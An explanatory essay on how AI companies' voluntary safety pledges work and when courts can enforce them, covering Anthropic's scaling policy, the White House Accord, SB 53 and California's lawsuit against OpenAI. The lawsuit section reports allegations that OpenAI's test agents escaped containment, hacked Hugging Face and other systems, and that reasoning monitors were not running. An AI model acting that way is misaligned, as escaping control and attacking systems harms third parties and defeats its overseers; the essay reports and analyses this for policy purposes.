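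Anthropic responded by removing the penalty. It will now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall danger and explains why it is going ahead. If a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models are risky anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. This gives the trustees a say they lack over ordinary launches, though the board can change the policy after consulting them. Anthropic could instead have kept the pause and let someone with no stake in the outcome decide when a model had crossed the threshold. It requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, and Williams and Freund complain that it will mostly be "grading its own homework".

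### What did breaking it cost?

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, but came to think an honest retreat was better than a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

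Customers and investors seem to have minded much less. Anthropic's sales kept growing fast, and investors bought its shares eagerly in November. Sales might have grown faster if the company had kept the pledge, but any punishment was too small to see from outside. This suggests v is low for promises about catastrophic risk, at least among Anthropic's customers and investors.

The timing makes the episode harder to judge. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it required a pause, when the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky argues that withdrawing it at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other developers. He is probably right, but because Anthropic acted early, nobody will find out whether it would have kept the promise when that required a great sacrifice.

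A company can also be cautious without a pledge. Anthropic restricted Mythos after dropping its pause commitment. Amodei says Anthropic had models of that class in February and probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding them back from general sale until June. Karnofsky predicted that a policy like the old one would not make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's postponed training run later in 2026 are partial counterexamples, though the known delays lasted only weeks and followed serious incidents.

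### How well do companies keep their pledges?

These cases are famous partly because something went wrong, so they may make pledges look worse than they are. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a broader sample, all 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. The companies' commitments included attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the files a thief would need to copy a model) and reporting on safety.

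Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each company a point for every criterion that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), while Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, got four points. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

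A company with a low score may still have kept its pledge, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. The pledge also may not have caused the high scores, since those companies might have done the same work without it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the six highest scores, perhaps because they have more reputation to lose or simply more staff to write documents. The study's clearest finding is that the public often can't tell whether a company has kept its pledge, which weakens the pledge in the repeated game.

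At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, a pledge that is easier to check. Others signed later. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks like Anthropic's by early 2026, so at least four signatories had apparently not produced one. A published framework may also be weak. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks experts to grade companies' safety work more broadly, and no company scored above a C+ in either 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index.

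### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

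The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company must monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't unintentionally hack other systems. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor must also assess it. An independent committee of the company's board must receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces these clauses and a statement that it may make sense to turn them into law later.

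Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and let the public verify compliance. The accord does badly on both counts. None of its four clauses specifies what level of risk is too high, when a company must pause or whether it must publish the auditor's findings. It also creates no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment.

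OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees for safety and had promised to admit outside evaluators, so the accord commits them to little that is new. It may matter more for companies that had promised less. All six have now made a public promise, and a company that never hires an auditor would find it hard to explain why.

### Why make promises that a company can change?

Companies can make pledges much faster than legislatures can pass laws. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and Anthropic says the idea then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Karnofsky thinks legislators more readily require practices that companies already follow. If so, even a pledge that a company later drops can have a lasting effect.

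A pledge is also much easier to correct than a court order or statute. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed its teams to favour frequent testing over other work. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fourth revision since February. Karnofsky adds that rigid rules encourage staff to satisfy the letter of a requirement they think unreasonable, and can turn them against safety work in general.

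Lawyers are also likely to remove ambitious promises from any text that a court might enforce. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI promises less in the document it wrote to comply with safety laws than in its voluntary framework. OpenAI promises in the framework to work with outside testers, but says in the legal document only that it "may" seek outside input. The coalition treats the difference as a retreat, but a company could reasonably aim to do more than it will guarantee under threat of a fine.

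A company that is free to correct a pledge is also free to abandon it, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it has done. They would have a better chance if companies announced changes in advance. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, whereas OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its structure. A few months' notice before weakening a safety pledge would rarely hinder an honest correction, and it would give staff and customers time to object while the company could still reconsider.

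## When can a public safety promise be enforced in court?

Suppose the executive's company says on its website that it explains every odd test result before it releases a model. The company has no contract with its readers and can delete the statement at any time. But if the statement is untrue, the company may already have broken the law, because several statutes punish businesses that mislead customers or investors. Newer statutes also require large AI developers to write safety policies and follow them.

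### Misleading customers

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win a claim of deception, the state's attorney general has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them or that anyone lost money. An executive's sincere belief in a false claim about testing would therefore not be a defence.

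A court can order the company to stop, return customers' money and pay up to $2,500 for each violation. The total depends on how the judge counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, with leaflets and other communications each counted as separate violations. Counted that way, a false safety claim sent to a million customers could in theory cost the company $2.5 billion, though judges can set a much lower penalty per violation.

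Private plaintiffs have a harder task under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Since 2004 they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and they can't collect penalties. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) added a UCL claim to claims of negligence and defective design. The law is less useful to a patient whose hospital shut down after a criminal misused a model, since she didn't rely on the developer's promises to buy anything.

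An AI company's claim about how it tests models is easier to challenge in court than its opinion about the future of AI, because the US constitution protects public debate more strongly than advertising. A company could argue that all its statements about safety belong to public debate, as Nike did after it publicly defended working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court rejected that argument in 2002 for factual claims that a company makes about its own operations to promote sales. The US Supreme Court later dismissed the case without settling the question.

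The federal equivalent is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which only the FTC can enforce. Under the FTC's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Outsiders can ask the FTC to act, as the privacy group EPIC did in *In re OpenAI* (2024), but they can't force it to. A first case often ends in an order to stop, and the company faces heavy penalties only if it disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order about privacy in 2012, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. The FTC is now investigating the whole AI industry, though such inquiries can take years, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026).

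These laws punish deception, and not every broken promise is deceptive. OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power would have been deceptive if its leaders never meant to keep it, but not if they changed their minds later. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment before the commitment required a pause, so it would be hard to show that it deceived anyone. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and they did not seem to mind much when Anthropic withdrew it.

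### Misleading investors

Securities fraud rules also apply to private companies, but a stock market listing creates many more investors who can sue, and a share price that shows what they lost. Under the general rule, an investor must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to a reasonable investor, that it acted knowingly or recklessly, and that she lost money as a result. Under the stricter rule for prospectuses, which applies to Anthropic's November offering, a company is liable for an important misstatement even if it made an honest mistake.

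Courts usually dismiss suits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a claim based on the health insurer Cigna's general statements about its commitment to following the rules. A suit over "We take safety extremely seriously" would almost certainly fail too. Boeing made a more specific claim after the first 737 MAX crash, when it called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Boeing knew by then that MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, was a continuing safety problem. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle without admitting the allegations.

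"We believe this model is safe" falls between the two. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in a prospectus can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful although its own lawyers have advised otherwise. A company that declares a model safe after refusing its safety team another month is in a similar position. The investor doesn't have to show that the executives privately had doubts, so the rule can apply even when motivated reasoning has convinced them that the model is safe. But the court added that an opinion isn't misleading merely because some facts point the other way, so one tester's doubts would probably not be enough.

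Promises about future conduct are harder to challenge in court. A federal safe harbour protects many plans and forecasts if the company attaches specific warnings, but it doesn't cover those made in an initial public offering.

Securities law also compensates investors rather than the people a model harms, and only for losses that the deception caused. If shareholders don't care whether a company keeps a safety promise, breaking it is unlikely to move the share price, and they have no loss to recover.

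### Statutes that turn a policy into a duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they have done so (Fortune, 2026). The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law excuses inaccurate statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

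What the duty requires depends largely on what the company wrote, and ambiguous wording can give the company a defence in court. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high hacking ability, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune reported that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

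New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents under California's law.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, send it to the EU's AI Office and implement it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. For Anthropic, 3% of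 revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion, which matches the cost of a month's delay in the earlier example.

| Law | Who can enforce it | What they must show | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's UCL | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; people who lost money or property | A practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive | A court order, repayment, and up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
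| FTC Act | The FTC | A claim likely to mislead consumers on a point that matters to them | An order, then penalties for disobeying it |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | An important misstatement, and usually knowledge or recklessness | Damages for investors, or penalties |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Breach of the framework or another duty, or a misleading statement | Up to $1 million per violation |
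| RAISE Act (from 2027) | New York's attorney general | Breach of a statutory duty or a false statement | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Breach of the Act, or misleading information given to the Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, tests the first of these laws. The complaint, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, names the nonprofit, the public benefit corporation and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. Its title page cites the UCL and California's public nuisance law, but not SB 53.

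In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient, and ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

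These are allegations, but some of the assurances are specific enough to check. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI admitted the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The admission would help Bonta if OpenAI had promised to run such monitors on that kind of test. The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, and their exact wording will matter because a promise about ChatGPT might not cover an experiment on an unreleased model.

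According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Omitting the others would be deceptive if OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the larger figure is self-reported and doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

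The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. A public nuisance in California interferes with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and Bonta argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Local governments in California used the same law against three companies that had promoted lead paint, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI could answer that an attack on one company's servers violated that company's rights, not the public's. Bonta would presumably point to the other incidents in the complaint, which include intrusions into software repositories and an Australian government health website.

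Bonta wants OpenAI to repay money, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once against both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, so an order to change how the company works would matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* says the suit would force the company to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement might end the case before the public saw those documents.

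OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The complaint alleges that OpenAI stonewalled by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI denies this and says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe. Its argument that other laboratories have the same problem does not rebut the charge of misleading customers, though it may help show that OpenAI's precautions were normal at the time. Bonta had said in September that he was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

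No court has ruled on either claim. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. No news of a later filing had appeared by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due.

Other plaintiffs are trying different legal approaches. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users, and also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The suit was brought under Florida's deception statute, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Days before Bonta filed, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav, a Russian trade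 publication relaying MediaPost.

Public enforcement depends on officials who have other interests. Bonta, California's attorney general, holds elected office, and his state profits from the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, but a less independent attorney general might not have.

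### Do enforceable promises shrink?

OpenAI's two safety documents suggest how far promises can shrink when a state can fine a company for breaking them. OpenAI last updated its voluntary Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, written to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found these differences:

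| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for compliance) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches "critical" ability in biology or chemistry, hacking or AI research | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside experts | They test models and try to defeat safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Who judges threats, thresholds and safeguards | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The group has no such assigned role |
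| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Covered | Largely outside its scope |

The first and last rows matter most. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and classed Astra as critical for hacking in September. If the compliance document had contained the promise to stop, Bonta could have asked a court whether OpenAI had broken it. The document also largely leaves out unreleased research models, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires frameworks to address catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, so a court might find the document too narrow.

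Anthropic also keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025 for SB 53, covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control, and explains how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic treats its Responsible Scaling Policy, including the remaining promises to delay, as voluntary. But the enforceable framework went further on cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy then in force had set no formal threshold.

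A modest minimum that a court will enforce may be worth more than an ambitious promise that a company can ignore. SB 53 also binds a company's large rivals. Under it, an official can demand evidence that the company did what it wrote, while critics who rely on the company's blog posts have to wait for a leak.

This reply is weaker because the company mostly writes its own minimum and can change it. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An executive who sees that a launch would break the framework could therefore weaken it first. If she doesn't, a fine of $1 million is small compared with $1 billion in lost sales. The attorney general might also try to get a court order under the UCL, which covers "unlawful" practices, and that would be a more serious threat.

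Legislators could limit how far companies shrink their commitments by specifying more of what a framework must contain. The EU code does this for outside testing. It expects outside testing of the riskiest models unless the developer can show that a model is as safe as one already assessed or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. A signatory gains little by writing "may" in its own framework if the code says "will". But detailed rules go out of date, and a company can't correct them the way it can correct its own policy.

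Both companies have both kinds of document. The danger is that a company will get public credit for the ambitious one while accepting legal responsibility only for the modest one. Deception law partly prevents this. If OpenAI told customers that outside experts test its models when they don't, an attorney general could sue regardless of where the claim appeared, and SB 53 separately forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company can avoid this liability by making clear which of its statements are ambitions, which is also more honest.

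Punishing misstatements could also make companies disclose less about their failures. OpenAI itself supplied the figure of 80 incidents, and its lawyers may regret that. Voluntary disclosure is therefore a poor basis for enforcement, and SB 53 sensibly requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Silence only partly protects a company, because a developer that never promised anything could still face a public nuisance claim or a negligence suit from the people its model hurt.
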